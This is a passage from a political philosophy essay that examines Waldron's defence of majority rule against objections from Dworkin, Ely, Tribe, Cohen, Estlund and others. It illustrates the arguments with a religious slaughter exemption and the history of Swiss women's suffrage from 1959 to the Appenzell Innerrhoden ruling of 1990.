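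Critics object that a majority vote can't settle a dispute about the conditions of majority voting without assuming the answer. Waldron considers this objection by imagining that citizens disagree about whether a right, X, is a condition of legitimate majority decisions. The minority's exemption can serve as X.

Suppose first that the minority lacks the exemption and a majority votes to refuse it. The minority can reasonably deny that the vote settled the matter legitimately. But on the minority's own view, a vote to *grant* the exemption would have the same defect, because people who lacked the right would have taken part. A ruling by a monarch or a court would usually be no more legitimate, since a right important enough to be a condition of legitimate democracy is probably a condition of any legitimate government. Where the missing right is the vote itself, Waldron thinks people may be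 in a "legitimacy-free zone".

Now suppose the minority has always had the exemption and the majority votes to abolish it. Waldron says the minority can't call this decision illegitimate, because at the time of the vote everyone had the right that the minority considered essential. It can question the legitimacy only of later decisions, including any decision to restore the exemption.

This second verdict rests on the assumption that legitimacy depends only on the conditions under which people vote. Dworkin and Christiano can reply that it also depends on what the vote does to people. If a majority that denies people's equality has no authority, then a vote to outlaw the minority's religion lacks authority from the start, even if every member of the minority was free to worship until then. Waldron's example therefore does not refute the thick reading, because it relies on an assumption that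 Dworkin and Christiano can reject.

Waldron's point about disagreement is stronger. Even if some outcomes are illegitimate from the start, someone has to identify them, and citizens will not always agree. But that does not show that the majority must have the last word about everything. The London Review of Books reviewer observes that Waldron would presumably fix universal suffrage in place although some people still reject votes for women, and asks why he should not do the same for freedom of religion. Both guarantees rest on disputed judgements about justice.

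### Ely and Tribe

American lawyers had already debated whether a theory could protect democratic procedure without taking sides on substance. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), John Hart Ely argued that judges should leave the choice of values to elected legislatures and step in only to keep the political process open and protect minorities that prejudice had effectively shut out of it. On this theory, judges could restore the butcher's vote if the majority took it away, but they could strike down the slaughter law only if it resulted from a failure of the political process.

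Laurence Tribe replied the same year in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* that people value an open political process for substantive reasons, such as the dignity of those who take part, and that the U.S. Constitution also protects religion and property for their own sake. He thought Ely's concern with prejudice depended on substantive judgments too. Pickpockets also lose in every legislature, but nobody thinks the process has failed them, because nobody thinks people have a right to pick pockets. A judge can't distinguish a law against pickpockets from a law against Catholics without a view about which activities people have a right to pursue.

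To decide whether prejudice lay behind the slaughter law, a judge would have to decide whether slaughter without stunning is simply cruelty or a protected exercise of religion, which is the dispute Ely wanted to leave to the legislature. If it is simply cruelty, voters who oppose it need be no more prejudiced than voters who oppose theft, but if it is a protected exercise of religion, their readiness to forbid it looks more suspicious.

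Tribe's argument is weaker against Waldron, whose account does not require officials to examine the majority's motives, or to hold any opinion about animals or God, before counting the votes. But Waldron denies legitimacy to majorities that act out of contempt, so a citizen judging whether the slaughter law is such a case needs some view of what the minority was owed.

### Cohen on procedure and substance

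In *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994), Joshua Cohen argues that democracy depends on substantive values in its preconditions, its implications and its rationale. He is replying to the view that moral disagreement undermines substantive principles but not procedures, which he sums up in the slogan that people may reasonably demand to be heard, but not to win. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire had defended this view against Rawls, arguing that people with different moralities can agree on a fair way to argue and decide but not on which outcomes are fair.

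To illustrate the preconditions, Cohen imagines a society whose members belong to different religions and agree to settle their differences democratically. A majority then passes a constitutional amendment that requires everyone to worship on Sunday. The amendment imposes no religious test for office, and opponents can still vote, speak and campaign for repeal. But some members' faith tells them to worship on another day, and they regard doing so as an obligation, not a preference. Cohen asks how they could have consented to a procedure that might realistically produce such a law. He thinks agreement on a procedure is more likely if the constitution protects certain interests from its outcome.

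One could reply that the society merely needs a different procedure, such as a two-thirds threshold for laws about religion. Cohen says this reply "gives away the game". If the higher threshold is fairer because it protects religious practice better, people need to agree that religious practice deserves protection before they can agree that the procedure is fair. He does not insist on judicial review and accepts that a less majoritarian legislature might protect religion as well as a court could.

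Cohen's argument supports freedom of worship more clearly than it supports the butcher's exemption. The minority may regard its rules of slaughter as an obligation too, and so refuse to consent to a procedure that could forbid them. But some of its opponents may feel an equally strong duty to prevent animal suffering, and could refuse to consent to a constitution that guaranteed the exemption. Worship on a Saturday does no comparable harm to anyone, so guaranteeing it burdens those who disagree much less.

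Democratic procedure also bears on which reasons citizens may give. According to Cohen, anyone who accepts that nearly all adults should have equal access to political decisions can't consistently argue, within that process, that some people are worth less than others. A voter who says "Their interests don't count as much as ours" rejects the idea that justifies giving everyone a vote. This would exclude some arguments for the slaughter law but not the argument from animal pain.

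Cohen suggests that democratic politics may gradually strengthen this commitment to equality. He cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who saw a rough pattern of this in stable democracies, and offers the history of socialist parties as a possible explanation. These parties began by representing industrial workers, but workers did not become a majority, so the parties had to appeal to citizens in general to win elections. This pressure would be weaker where one group has a permanent majority, as the Protestants do in Arneson's example of Northern Ireland, because that group can win without appealing to anyone else.

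In discussing the rationale for democracy, Cohen asks why people should insist on being heard at all. One reason is that many have moral or religious convictions that compel them to speak about public affairs. Another is that equal political standing gives people public recognition, which supports their self-worth. Neither reason applies only to politics. The faith that leads the butcher to speak at a public meeting also governs how he worships and works, so a society that takes his convictions seriously in the meeting has a reason to take them seriously elsewhere. Waldron's concession extends beyond politics in the same way.

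Cohen then argues that the interest in recognition supports equal opportunity and Rawls's difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Many people who support equal votes and religious freedom reject the difference principle, so even if Cohen's argument is sound, its conclusion is much more controversial than its democratic starting point.

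He considers the objection that agreement on both procedure and substance must be harder to reach than agreement on procedure alone, and answers with an analogy to mathematics. Philosophers of mathematics disagree about which methods of proof are acceptable. If "theorem" meant only a result they all accepted, stricter views would leave fewer theorems, but they would never leave theorems about even numbers and none about odd ones. Similarly, growing moral disagreement would reduce what people can agree on, but it would not leave them agreeing on procedure alone.

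The analogy is weaker than the point it illustrates. Whether a number is even or odd has nothing to do with what makes a proof controversial, but people do sometimes accept a procedure because they cannot agree on a result. Cohen acknowledges that losers often tolerate outcomes they find deeply objectionable if they had a fair chance to make their case. He replies that this makes fair procedure an important value, but not the only fundamental one. That seems right, and it fits the example of the hundred citizens above, most of whom wanted both equal votes and some protection for worship.

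Cohen concludes only that if people with different moralities can agree on democratic procedures, they can also agree on some substantive principles. He notes that a nihilist could accept this connection and infer that they can agree on neither. By his argument, citizens who already accept equal votes have similar grounds for guaranteeing the butcher's freedom to worship, but the argument gives someone who rejects equal standing no reason to accept either.

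## Whether a disputed premise can make decisions binding

Suppose the owner of a slaughterhouse agrees with Mill that educated people should have extra votes. Of every 100 citizens, 30 are graduates. The graduates voted against the slaughter law by 22 to 8, and the other 70 voted for it by 52 to 18. With equal votes, the law passes by 60 to 40. If each graduate had three votes, it would fail by 84 to 76. The owner has thought hard about this, wants laws that are good for everyone, and concludes that the citizens have not validly passed this one.

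Unlike the butcher, who disputes what the citizens decided, the owner disputes their way of deciding. The strong claim in the presupposition objection is that the vote has no more authority over the owner than a decree based on the correct view of religious freedom would have over the majority.

### Three claims that conflict

Estlund finds three claims in Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* that cannot all be true:

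- *No Reasonable Objection.* Political power is illegitimate unless it has a basis that is beyond reasonable objection.
- *Deep Disagreement.* No position about what fairness, justice or legitimacy requires is beyond reasonable disagreement.
- *Fair Proceduralism.* A decision can have authority because people made it by deliberating and voting in a way that was fair to all citizens and points of view.

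The slaughter law shows how they conflict. Under No Reasonable Objection, the state has legitimate power over the owner only if that power has a basis nobody can reasonably reject. The proposed basis is that fair votes bind people. But that is a position about legitimacy, so under Deep Disagreement somebody can reasonably reject it. The law is therefore illegitimate, and Fair Proceduralism is false.

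The same reasoning defeats any claim to authority by a court, a monarch or a priest, since each claim would also rest on some position about legitimacy. No Reasonable Objection and Deep Disagreement together lead to philosophical anarchism, the view that no claim to political authority is legitimate. Robert Paul Wolff defended anarchism of this kind in 1970, but Waldron believes that majority decisions can oblige people to obey.

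Estlund infers the first two claims from the way Waldron argues, though Waldron never states them in these words. Waldron holds that political authority must be justifiable to each person it binds, including many who are mistaken. He rejects limits on majorities because conscientious people could reject the view of rights behind those limits.

How plausible each premise is depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means competent and in good faith, as it usually does for Waldron, Deep Disagreement is plausible and the owner is an example of it. But No Reasonable Objection is then very demanding, because one thoughtful dissenter can deprive a government of legitimacy. In Estlund's stricter sense, which covers only objections weighty enough to defeat a claim to authority, No Reasonable Objection is close to a truism. Deep Disagreement then becomes the bold claim, because pointing to sincere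 people who disagree would no longer establish it.

Citizens could perhaps accept the vote for different reasons, the butcher because it keeps the peace and the professor because it treats people as equals. They would then not need a single shared basis, but the owner would still have no reason to accept equal votes as binding. Ten of the hundred citizens imagined earlier rejected equal votes, and the problem would remain if even one of them had a reasonable objection.

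### Exempting equal standing

Estlund recommends giving up Deep Disagreement. Waldron could then say that people can reasonably disagree about rights, justice and the common good, but cannot reasonably deny that they should settle those disagreements by a fair democratic process. The owner's objection would still be sincere and intelligent, but it would not stop the law from being binding.

Waldron has a good reason to resist, since he thinks it drastic, and often unseemly, to treat the views of conscientious citizens as so defective that a political justification may ignore them. Estlund takes this warning seriously but thinks we cannot heed it completely. If we discounted only crazy and vicious objections, every account of legitimacy, including Waldron's, would still face some objection that defeats it. So anyone who accepts No Reasonable Objection and believes that government can be legitimate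 must discount some objections that are neither crazy nor vicious.

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund calls points of view "qualified" if objections based on them can defeat a justification, and "disqualified" if they can't. He disqualifies people who believe that their own race has a right to rule others. Disqualifying them is easy, but it is hard to find a rule that disqualifies the owner without simply listing the denial of equal standing as a disqualifying view. The minority could then ask why the denial of religious exemptions isn't listed too.

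A defender can answer that the demand for acceptability already includes equality, because requiring that power be acceptable to *each* person assumes that each person's point of view matters. Someone who thinks that other people don't count can hardly complain that nobody has justified a law to him. This is a good reason to give some principle of equality a special status, but the owner can accept that principle. She agrees that the state owes every citizen a justification and denies only that it owes every citizen an equal vote, which is again the gap between basic equality and equal standing.

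Maurino (2015) argues that Waldron's theory is consistent only if it assumes, as it already does implicitly, that right-holders are equal in agency and in their capacity for knowledge. That assumption would exclude the owner's view. But Maurino thinks that stating it openly would force Waldron to abandon or redefine two other parts of his theory, and would lead to the view that public deliberation has authority partly because it helps people find better answers.

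Exempting an abstract principle may not be enough either. Estlund points out in a note that if people can reasonably object to every practical way of applying a principle, the principle justifies no actual power. Citizens who agree on equal standing still disagree about electoral systems and campaign spending. A defender would have to say that a range of voting systems satisfies the principle well enough, and that nobody may reasonably refuse to be bound by one of them just because another would be better.

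Estlund suspects that Waldron avoids exempting any principle from reasonable objection because he fears what judges would do with it. If one account of democracy were beyond such objection, a supreme court might claim to know better than voters what that account required. Estlund replies that the court's power would need its own justification, and that people could reasonably doubt that judges would apply the principle better than a legislature.

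Estlund also doubts that fairness is the right thing to exempt, since a coin flip is fair too. He prefers *epistemic proceduralism*, the view that a fair procedure has authority partly because it tends to produce better decisions than chance. Waldron objects that people who disagree about justice have no uncontroversial way to tell which procedures produce just outcomes. Estlund answers that one can argue that a procedure is reliable without first settling what the right answers are. Scientists defend their methods of investigation this way, because they have no separate access to the truth to check those methods against.

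That reply makes epistemic proceduralism possible, but it also creates a new dispute. Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, argues that doing better than chance is far too low a standard. He imagines a barista who guesses each customer's order by tossing a coin that lands on the right answer 50.01 per cent of the time. The barista's beliefs are barely justified, if at all. Monaghan argues that a barely reliable political procedure likewise confers barely any legitimacy if legitimacy comes in degrees, and none if legitimacy has a threshold.

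Monaghan adds that a procedure's failures must not be predictable and must be spread fairly evenly across the population. If ninety of a country's last hundred laws were just, but the other ten all wrongly restricted the same religious minority, the procedure would still fail his test. Conscientious people could disagree with him about where to set these standards. The more a theory adds to equal standing to explain why votes bind, the more it has to place beyond reasonable objection.

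### Giving up the demand for acceptability

A supporter of majority rule could instead reject No Reasonable Objection. Equal votes would then bind the owner if equal standing is a sound principle, even if she could reasonably reject it. This is roughly Eisgruber's position, since he denies that disagreement alone obliges anyone to be neutral.

If a disputed premise can make decisions binding, the supporter can no longer object to other people's use of power merely because it rests on something disputed. Waldron relies on that objection against judges or officials who propose to act on their own view of rights. If a disputed view of equality can bind the owner, a judge may wonder why a disputed view of religious freedom can't bind the majority.

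In *Waldron on law and disagreement*, Christiano (2000) presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If people reasonably disagree about everything, they reasonably disagree about Waldron's account of legitimacy too. If they reasonably disagree about only some things, Waldron has not refuted opponents who say that some existing disagreement about justice is unreasonable. Those opponents could argue, for example, that religious freedom is beyond reasonable dispute.

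Even if a reason need not be acceptable to everyone, some disputed reasons are better than others. Waldron gives the example of national self-determination, which he uses against Raz's view that only reasons about outcomes matter in choosing a procedure. Most people see some reason for each society to settle its own disputes about rights without a decree from a neighbouring government or a former colonial power. Some think international authority should sometimes prevail, and they may be right, but few deny that self-determination counts for something. A citizen can appeal to it without showing that nobody could reasonably object.

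Some thoughtful people reject the No Reasonable Objection principle itself. Estlund defends it as a truth about justification that could hold even if some people deny it. If a disputed truth about justification can show that a government acts wrongly, it is not obvious why a disputed truth about equality could never show that a government acts rightly. Estlund could reply that using force against people needs a stronger justification than refraining does. That reply is plausible for a fine or a prison sentence, but weaker where inaction also leaves someone at another person's mercy, as when the state declines to stop an assault.

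### Fining people who need not obey

Replying to Estlund at a philosophy conference in Berkeley in 1999, Waldron proposed instead to require acceptability for a duty to obey but not for permission to enforce. If the owner's objection to equal votes is reasonable, she has no duty to obey the slaughter law, but the inspector may still fine her for breaking it. Fair majority procedures would still explain when the state may use force.

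The two parts of legitimacy, permission to exercise political power and a duty to obey, can be separated. Monaghan uses "legitimacy" only for the permission and says that it implies no duty of obedience. Sadurski (2006), in *Law's Legitimacy and 'Democracy-Plus'*, argues that even when a law is justified, a duty to obey it needs a further argument.

Estlund accepts that a state may be permitted to coerce people who have no duty to obey it, but thinks Waldron has no good reason to separate the permission from the duty here. If the state may coerce people who reasonably reject the basis of its power, then even before anyone voted, officials could have enforced the best policy on slaughter, whatever it was, and nobody would have needed a majority procedure. Officials would only have had to admit that people who reasonably disagreed had no duty to obey. Waldron applies the demand for acceptability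 to people who would enforce their own view of justice, but not to majority rule.

Estlund also thinks the demand has a deeper source that covers enforcement. This is his "anti-boss" principle, that nobody may have authority over other people unless that authority is compatible with what they could reasonably accept. A person who takes the owner's money by force acts as her boss at least as much as one who tells her she has a duty to pay, since she can ignore a claim about her duties more easily than she can ignore the inspector.

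Waldron could look for a reason that applies only to enforcement. If each inspector enforced his own view of religious freedom, one would fine the owner and another would let her continue, so a permission to enforce has to refer to a common rule. But a monarch's decree would also be a common rule, so Waldron would still need equal standing, or something like it, to favour a vote. He would then be relying on that premise to justify enforcement without requiring that everyone could reasonably accept it. This would mean giving up part of No Reasonable Objection, and he would need to give the same explanation as someone who gave up all of it. His conclusion would also be weaker, since majority decisions would create duties only for people with no reasonable objection to majority rule.

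### Procedures for choosing procedures

Citizens who disagree about whether to count votes equally could vote on that question, but then they would have to decide how to count those votes. Christiano, quoted by Waldron, warns that if people disagree at every stage, "we will be unable to stop the regress of procedures".

Waldron thinks disagreement goes "all the way down", which creates a similar problem for citizens. He had argued against Dworkin that people who want different results can't choose institutions by the results those institutions produce. If they had agreed on which results to aim for, they must have used an earlier procedure to reach that agreement, and they could not have chosen that procedure by its results. But they also disagree about what makes a procedure fair, so they seem unable to choose institutions by that standard either.

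Waldron answers that people can use a procedure without endorsing it. Suppose they use procedure A to decide whether to keep A or change to B, and they vote to keep A. He says they used A only because it is the one they are "stuck with for the time being", and that this does not privilege it. They can accept the result as a practical matter and leave open whether A is legitimate.

The starting procedure can still determine the result, even when citizens' opinions are the same. Suppose that sixty per cent of citizens want majority decision for all questions and forty per cent want a two-thirds rule. If they start with majority decision, they keep it. If they start with the two-thirds rule, they keep that, because sixty per cent is not enough to change it. The people who wanted the other rule have a real complaint, even if nobody intended to favour the existing one.

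Waldron (2006), in *Disagreement and Response*, a reply to the philosopher David Enoch and other critics, says more about why people go along with a common decision. He compares their position to the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening in different ways but would rather be together than apart. In the dispute over voting rules, each group might assign a value of 2 to everyone using its favourite rule, 1 to everyone using the other rule, and 0 to each group following its own. Once one rule is in use, neither group gains by abandoning it alone. Even the owner then has a reason to comply that she can see without believing in equal standing.

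This reason applies only to people who prefer a common settlement to acting alone, and Waldron accepts that they may do so on some issues and not others. His example is the American abolitionist John Brown, who might have cooperated with his fellow citizens on many matters but chose to fight slavery alone rather than accept what the political process was producing in the mid-nineteenth century. Other opponents of slavery complied. If the butcher would rather break the law than give up his rules of slaughter, the need for coordination gives him no reason to obey.

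Critics object that this practical defence is no longer about participation, since it supports majority rule only where people already have it. If a hereditary council had always settled such matters, the same defence would support keeping the council. Waldron partly concedes this, saying that people could also adopt a results-based test for purely practical reasons. But he maintains that rule by a few has a defect that majority rule lacks, because it gives most citizens no voice or vote in the final decision. He can hold this as his own moral judgement even where the community shares no standard of legitimacy, but he then relies on the value of an equal say, not on practical necessity.

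The regress may be less threatening than it looks. Waldron complains that Christiano never shows it to be vicious, which it would be if no procedure could have authority until an endless series of earlier procedures had authorised it. In *The Logic of Legitimacy*, Zurn (2010) discusses an objection of this form, that if a constitution needs democratic endorsement, so do the procedures people use to endorse it, and so on without end. Zurn blames such paradoxes on a mistaken picture of how normative standards work, not on any particular account of what makes government legitimate.

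A procedure could instead have authority because of its own features, such as giving everyone an equal say, even if nobody ever voted to adopt it. The series would then end with a moral claim about those features. People could dispute that claim, but they would not need an earlier vote to authorize each vote. A court can avoid the same problem by appealing to its impartiality, for example, rather than to an earlier ruling that gave courts authority.

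### Are the two disputes on a par?

Critics point out that Waldron's demand that a procedure settle disagreements is ambiguous. It may require that the procedure produce a decision people can act on, or that everyone accept the decision as legitimate. A monarch can meet the first requirement, but no procedure is sure to meet the second. If disputes about procedure differ from disputes about outcomes in a way that helps the case for majority rule, the difference must rest on a requirement stronger than the first and weaker than the second.

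A procedure that some people reject may still have support on both sides of a particular dispute. Suppose that fifty-four of the sixty citizens who favour the slaughter law accept equal votes, as do thirty-six of the forty who oppose it, but none of the sixty accepts the exemption. Equal votes then give both sides a common basis that the exemption does not, even though ten citizens reject equal votes. This advantage depends on how opinions happen to divide. If nearly everyone who opposed the law also rejected equal votes, a vote would look to them like their opponents' method of winning. The owner is already in that position, because the rule she disputes decides the outcome against her.

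Reasons about outcomes can also sometimes win support from people who disagree about which outcome is right. Waldron agrees with Kavanagh that people can compare how likely legislatures and courts are to find the truth about rights, whatever it turns out to be, by looking at how each body works. The butcher and his opponents might agree, for example, that a good procedure should include hearing evidence from the people a law affects.

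Some philosophers think the case for democracy depends on how deeply people reasonably disagree about justice. On their view, democracy is valuable only for its results, if at all, when this disagreement is limited. But when it is deep, as they think it is in actual politics, equal respect itself requires democracy, and so does justice. This explains why disagreement about exemptions could strengthen the case for a vote instead of weakening it. However, the explanation uses equal respect as a premise, and the owner can say that Mill's scheme respects her fellow citizens too. If her disagreement is as reasonable as the butcher's, these philosophers still have to explain why respect requires responding to his disagreement in a way that overrides hers.

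A better argument for an asymmetry is that a true principle of equal standing would bear directly on who may decide, whereas a true principle of religious freedom might show that the slaughter law is unjust without showing who may repeal it. Estlund warns against inferring authority from expertise, and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Someone who would impose the correct view of religious freedom therefore needs a second premise, that people who are correct about rights may impose their view on others. That premise is also a principle of authority, and at least as many people dispute it as dispute equal votes.

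Few people accept in other settings that a decision has authority only when it is correct. Monaghan cites Estlund's example of a jailer who believes that a jury convicted the wrong person. If verdicts had authority only when they were correct, the jailer should ignore the verdict and act on his own opinion of the prisoner's guilt. Most people think that a properly conducted trial can make it permissible to carry out a mistaken verdict, at least until someone overturns it. They can think this without agreeing on a complete theory of fair trials.

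To defeat the strong claim, a supporter of equal votes has to show that equal standing is a better principle of authority than the alternatives, and that its merits do not depend on who is right about slaughter. The supporter need not show that everyone accepts it. The argument against political ranking is the right kind of argument, because it gives a reason to reject rule by whoever is correct, as well as rule by monarchs. But Mill's scheme is also a principle of authority, and it too can produce an answer without first settling what religious freedom requires. The owner can agree that being right does not give anyone authority and still think that an examination should earn a citizen two more votes.

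## Votes about who may vote

On 1 February 1959, Swiss men voted by 654,939 to 323,727 against giving women the vote in federal matters, according to *1959 Swiss referendums*. Unlike the slaughterhouse owner who objects to equal votes but can at least vote against them, Swiss women had no vote on the question, so nobody could tell them afterwards that they had taken part as equals and lost.

Waldron's reasoning about the butcher's exemption applies here too. If people lack a right that some of them think essential to legitimate voting, a vote on that right is tainted whichever way it goes. Waldron finds it plausible that a majority of men "has no moral right" to decide for the whole community whether women may vote. This is a considerable concession, because he also argues that the terms of democracy are among the first things on which people demand a voice. But he doesn't think the men's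 lack of authority gives any to a monarch or a court. He calls the result a "legitimacy-free zone", in which nobody can settle the question with authority. In his view, people can at best hope that a legitimate democratic system "emerges somehow or other".

### Using the men's vote

Waldron thinks people in this position may still use whatever procedure they have, and that using it because they have no other does not privilege it. Votes in two Swiss cantons make this hard to believe. In November 1952, women in Geneva held a consultative vote on whether they wanted political rights. Parlamentsdienste's *Die Frauen und das Schweizer Parlament* (2026), a history published by the Swiss parliament, puts the turnout at 59 per cent and the yes vote at 85 per cent. The next year, Geneva's male voters rejected women's suffrage, with 43 per cent in favour. In Basel-Stadt in 1954, 73 per cent of the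 women who voted said yes, but 45 per cent of the men did.

If equal numbers of women and men had voted together and divided in these proportions, women's suffrage would have won about 64 per cent of the vote in Geneva and 59 per cent in Basel-Stadt. These estimates are rough, since women who opposed suffrage may have skipped a poll that had no legal force. Even so, the choice of electorate probably decided the outcome.

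Waldron could reply that he meant only that using the men's vote gives it no moral credit. A woman in Geneva could then deny that the result bound her, but she would still have no vote, and the men would still have the only procedure that counted.

Swiss politicians also had other options. In 1951 the National Council, the lower house of parliament, rejected by 70 votes to 13 a proposal to consult women before any popular vote. Peter von Roten, a Catholic conservative member, objected to letting one part of the people vote on the rights of the other. He argued that the French revolutionaries would never have abolished feudal privileges if they had asked the people who enjoyed them. He wanted parliament to extend the vote to women by ordinary law, which he said the constitution already allowed. The house rejected this by 114 to 8, and the government thought it unconstitutional. Another member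 pointed out that male voters would defeat any such law in a referendum. These alternatives had real difficulties, but parliament still had a choice when it decided to put the question to male voters.

Rielle (2010), in *«Der Staat, das ist der Mann»*, reports that many opponents of women's suffrage in parliament supported the 1959 bill or abstained because they wanted a popular vote. Some openly hoped that a defeat at the polls would remove the subject from politics for a long time.

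### Eisgruber's objection

Eisgruber calls Waldron's retreat to practical grounds a "depressing diagnosis". Eisgruber thinks that one answer may still be the best even where none is neutral, and that people can argue for it on its merits. A Swiss supporter of women's suffrage could therefore argue that an electorate of men and women had a better claim to decide than an electorate of men alone, without waiting for the men to agree.

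Waldron can partly reply that he denies only that the *community* has a standard of legitimacy in such a case. The women could say that the men were wrong, but not in the name of a community that was divided on the point. That is true, but it is unclear why legitimacy should need a standard that the whole community shares. If it did, the men could have prevented anyone from criticizing their monopoly on the vote in the community's name simply by rejecting the women's standard.

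His description of Switzerland in 1959 as a legitimacy-free zone also depends on a disputed moral judgement, that women had equal standing. A man who believed that women had no claim to a say would think that the proper electorate had met and decided, and that its vote had authority.

### From 1959 to 1971

According to Rielle, the opponents argued in 1959 that women did not want the vote, that politics would harm family life, and that female voters would outnumber male ones. They also objected that only men had to do military service. One of their slogans was that the state is the man. Some may have believed all this in good faith, but the argument about service fits badly with the constitution, which gave the vote to every Swiss man over twenty, whether or not he had served, unless the law specifically excluded him.

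The supporters' argument from duties was better. In the 1950s the government wanted to make civil defence compulsory for women too. Women's organisations answered that there should be no duties without rights, and the government brought forward its suffrage bill days before the vote on civil defence. Howard holds that people who share a duty to maintain just institutions should share in making the law, which helps explain why the complaint had force.

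In 1971 the men voted again and approved women's suffrage by 621,109 to 323,882, with a majority of the cantons also in favour, according to the government's official report (Bundesrat 1971). Several cantons had introduced women's suffrage since the previous vote, and supporters could point out that it had caused no upheaval. Switzerland's plans to join the European Convention on Human Rights also mattered. In *Das Ende der Männerdemokratie* (2010), Rielle describes how the government proposed to join with a reservation about women's votes, and how protests and then the upper house of parliament forced it to act on suffrage instead.

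On Waldron's analysis, the 1971 Swiss vote for women's suffrage is as tainted as the 1959 vote against it, because only men voted in both. He expects supporters of a right to accept such victories without worrying much about how they were won. The taint need not extend to later federal decisions. Women first took part in a federal vote in June 1971, and from then on the electorate met the condition that its critics had thought essential. The legitimate system had emerged "somehow or other", as Waldron hoped. But the men's approval came 52 years after members of parliament moved for women's suffrage in December 1918, and women who were already adults then spent most or all of their lives without a federal vote.

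Someone who openly relies on equal standing can treat the two votes differently. In Waldron's comparison with ownership, a thief has no right to sell a stolen bicycle but needs no title to return it to its owner. Similarly, the men needed authority over women to keep excluding them, but not to stop. The Swiss Federal Archives' *Women's suffrage in Switzerland* describes the all-male electorate as having "granted" women the vote. If women had equal standing all along, the men were returning what already belonged to women, and the 323,882 who voted no had no claim to the monopoly they lost against their will.

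This argument reaches the result that most people now accept, but it assumes the principle the voters were disputing. An opponent of women's suffrage in 1971 would have said that nobody had stolen anything. Waldron avoids that dispute only by treating a decision to admit women and a decision to exclude them as equally lacking in authority, which seems a serious drawback.

### Appenzell Innerrhoden

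The constitutional amendment of 1971 covered only federal votes. Its fourth paragraph let the cantons decide who could vote in their own affairs. Since only men had approved that paragraph, a defender of equal standing would give it no more authority over women than men's refusal in 1959 to let women vote.

Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small canton in the east, kept women from voting longer than any other canton. Its citizens make laws at the Landsgemeinde, an open-air assembly. According to Kanton Appenzell Innerrhoden's *Einführung des Frauenstimmrechtes (1990)*, a consultative poll of the canton's women in 1969 found 1,359 against women's suffrage and 1,093 in favour. In the 1971 federal vote, the canton's men voted 1,411 to 574 against. The combined total is 2,770 against and 1,667 in favour. This total is only an illustration, because the polls took place in different years and the men were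 voting on federal suffrage. But it suggests that men and women voting together, with equal votes, might well have decided that women should not vote.

Consulting the people left out is therefore not always enough. If the women of the canton had already had the vote and such a majority had taken it away, Waldron's reasoning about repeal would let the women who objected reject only later decisions, since everyone had a vote when the assembly decided on the repeal. A defender of equal standing would say that the repeal was invalid from the start, because each woman's claim to a say was her own, and the 1,359 who could choose to stay away from the assembly could not give up the votes of the other 1,093.

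Someone would have to declare the repeal invalid, but someone would also have to judge the decisions that followed it, which Waldron agrees would be in doubt.

In 1990 the canton's parliament unanimously recommended women's suffrage, but the men at the Landsgemeinde rejected it again, by about three to two. Two groups, 53 women and 49 men, complained to the Federal Supreme Court. On 27 November the court upheld both complaints, and women gained the vote in the canton at once. A new initiative for women's suffrage, signed by 1,185 men, had been pending for the next assembly and was no longer needed.

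Legal Anthology's *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons* summarises the court's reasoning. The judges had to reconcile the cantons' freedom under the 1971 amendment with a clause on the equality of men and women added to the federal constitution in 1981. They held that courts should read legal rules in light of present circumstances and views. The equality clause applied to the cantons as well as the federation, and it left the cantons other matters to decide, such as the voting age. The canton had had nine years to act. The judges therefore read "citizens" in the cantonal constitution to include women.

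Waldron sees a loss to democracy even when an unelected body gives the right answer, but in Appenzell Innerrhoden it is hard to say what the loss was. His reason is that any member of a community may reasonably ask to take part on equal terms in settling a question, and that it would be absurd to refuse because the question concerns democracy. The 53 women had that complaint against the assembly, and the court overruled a decision that half the adult citizens had no part in making.

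The strongest democratic objection to the ruling is that the court may have given the equality clause a meaning that some of its supporters had not approved. Women could vote in federal matters by 1981, so the electorate that approved the clause was more inclusive than the Landsgemeinde. But before that vote the government had said it believed the cantons' exception would stand, and some voters may have supported the clause on that understanding. Equal standing supports the women's right to vote whatever those voters thought, but a defender of the ruling needs a further argument to show that judges were entitled to enforce that right.

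One such argument is that the ruling left the canton's other laws to its citizens and changed only who could take part in making them. In 1959, opponents had warned that votes for women would endanger the Landsgemeinde. When women first took part in it in 1991, they and the men rejected a proposal to abolish it.

The same court had ruled the other way in 1957, when it rejected the claims of 1,414 women from French-speaking Switzerland by five votes to two. It reasoned that the makers of the constitution had clearly not intended women to vote, and it left any change to the legislature and the democratic process. Only men could vote in that process, and the women were contesting whether men could decide the matter alone. The court's deference therefore seems less modest than it first appears, though its reading of the text may have been sound.

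The men who complained in 1990 could already vote, but their grievance is understandable because they were owed a vote in a correctly composed assembly. In a later case, reproduced in Omnilex's *Landsgemeinde vote on total constitutional revision upheld*, the court cited the Appenzell ruling as authority for a claim to the correct composition of the electorate.

### The boundary problem

Nobody doubted that Swiss women belonged to Switzerland, but people often disagree about which group should be voting. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*, a name from a 1983 paper by Frederick Whelan.

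Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of Northern Ireland. A unionist may want the whole United Kingdom, or Northern Ireland alone, to vote on Northern Ireland's future, while an Irish nationalist may regard both boundaries as arbitrary. Both may sincerely want a democratic vote. On a smaller scale, Stockholm held a referendum on charging drivers to enter the city, and many people thought suburban commuters should have had a vote too.

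A vote on who should vote would need its own electorate, which leads to a regress like the one about procedures. Whelan concluded that democratic theory "cannot itself provide any solution" to disputes about boundaries, because a group must exist before it can decide anything democratically. He hoped that admitting this would moderate some of the claims people make for democracy.

A monarch or a court faces the same difficulty as a majority, because it also needs a territory and a set of subjects and cannot create its own authority over them by decree. But the difficulty is especially awkward for anyone who thinks a decision is legitimate only if a vote authorised it.

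Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, describes three main answers. Applied to the slaughter law, they give different electorates.

| Principle | Who should vote on the slaughter law | Moral claim behind it |
|---|---|---|
| All affected | Everyone whose interests the law affects, including farmers abroad who sell animals to the butcher | People need a say to protect their interests |
| All subjected | Everyone who must obey the law, including foreign residents | Nobody should have to obey laws without a share in making them |
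| Affinity | People who share national, social or cultural ties | A people with a common identity should govern itself |

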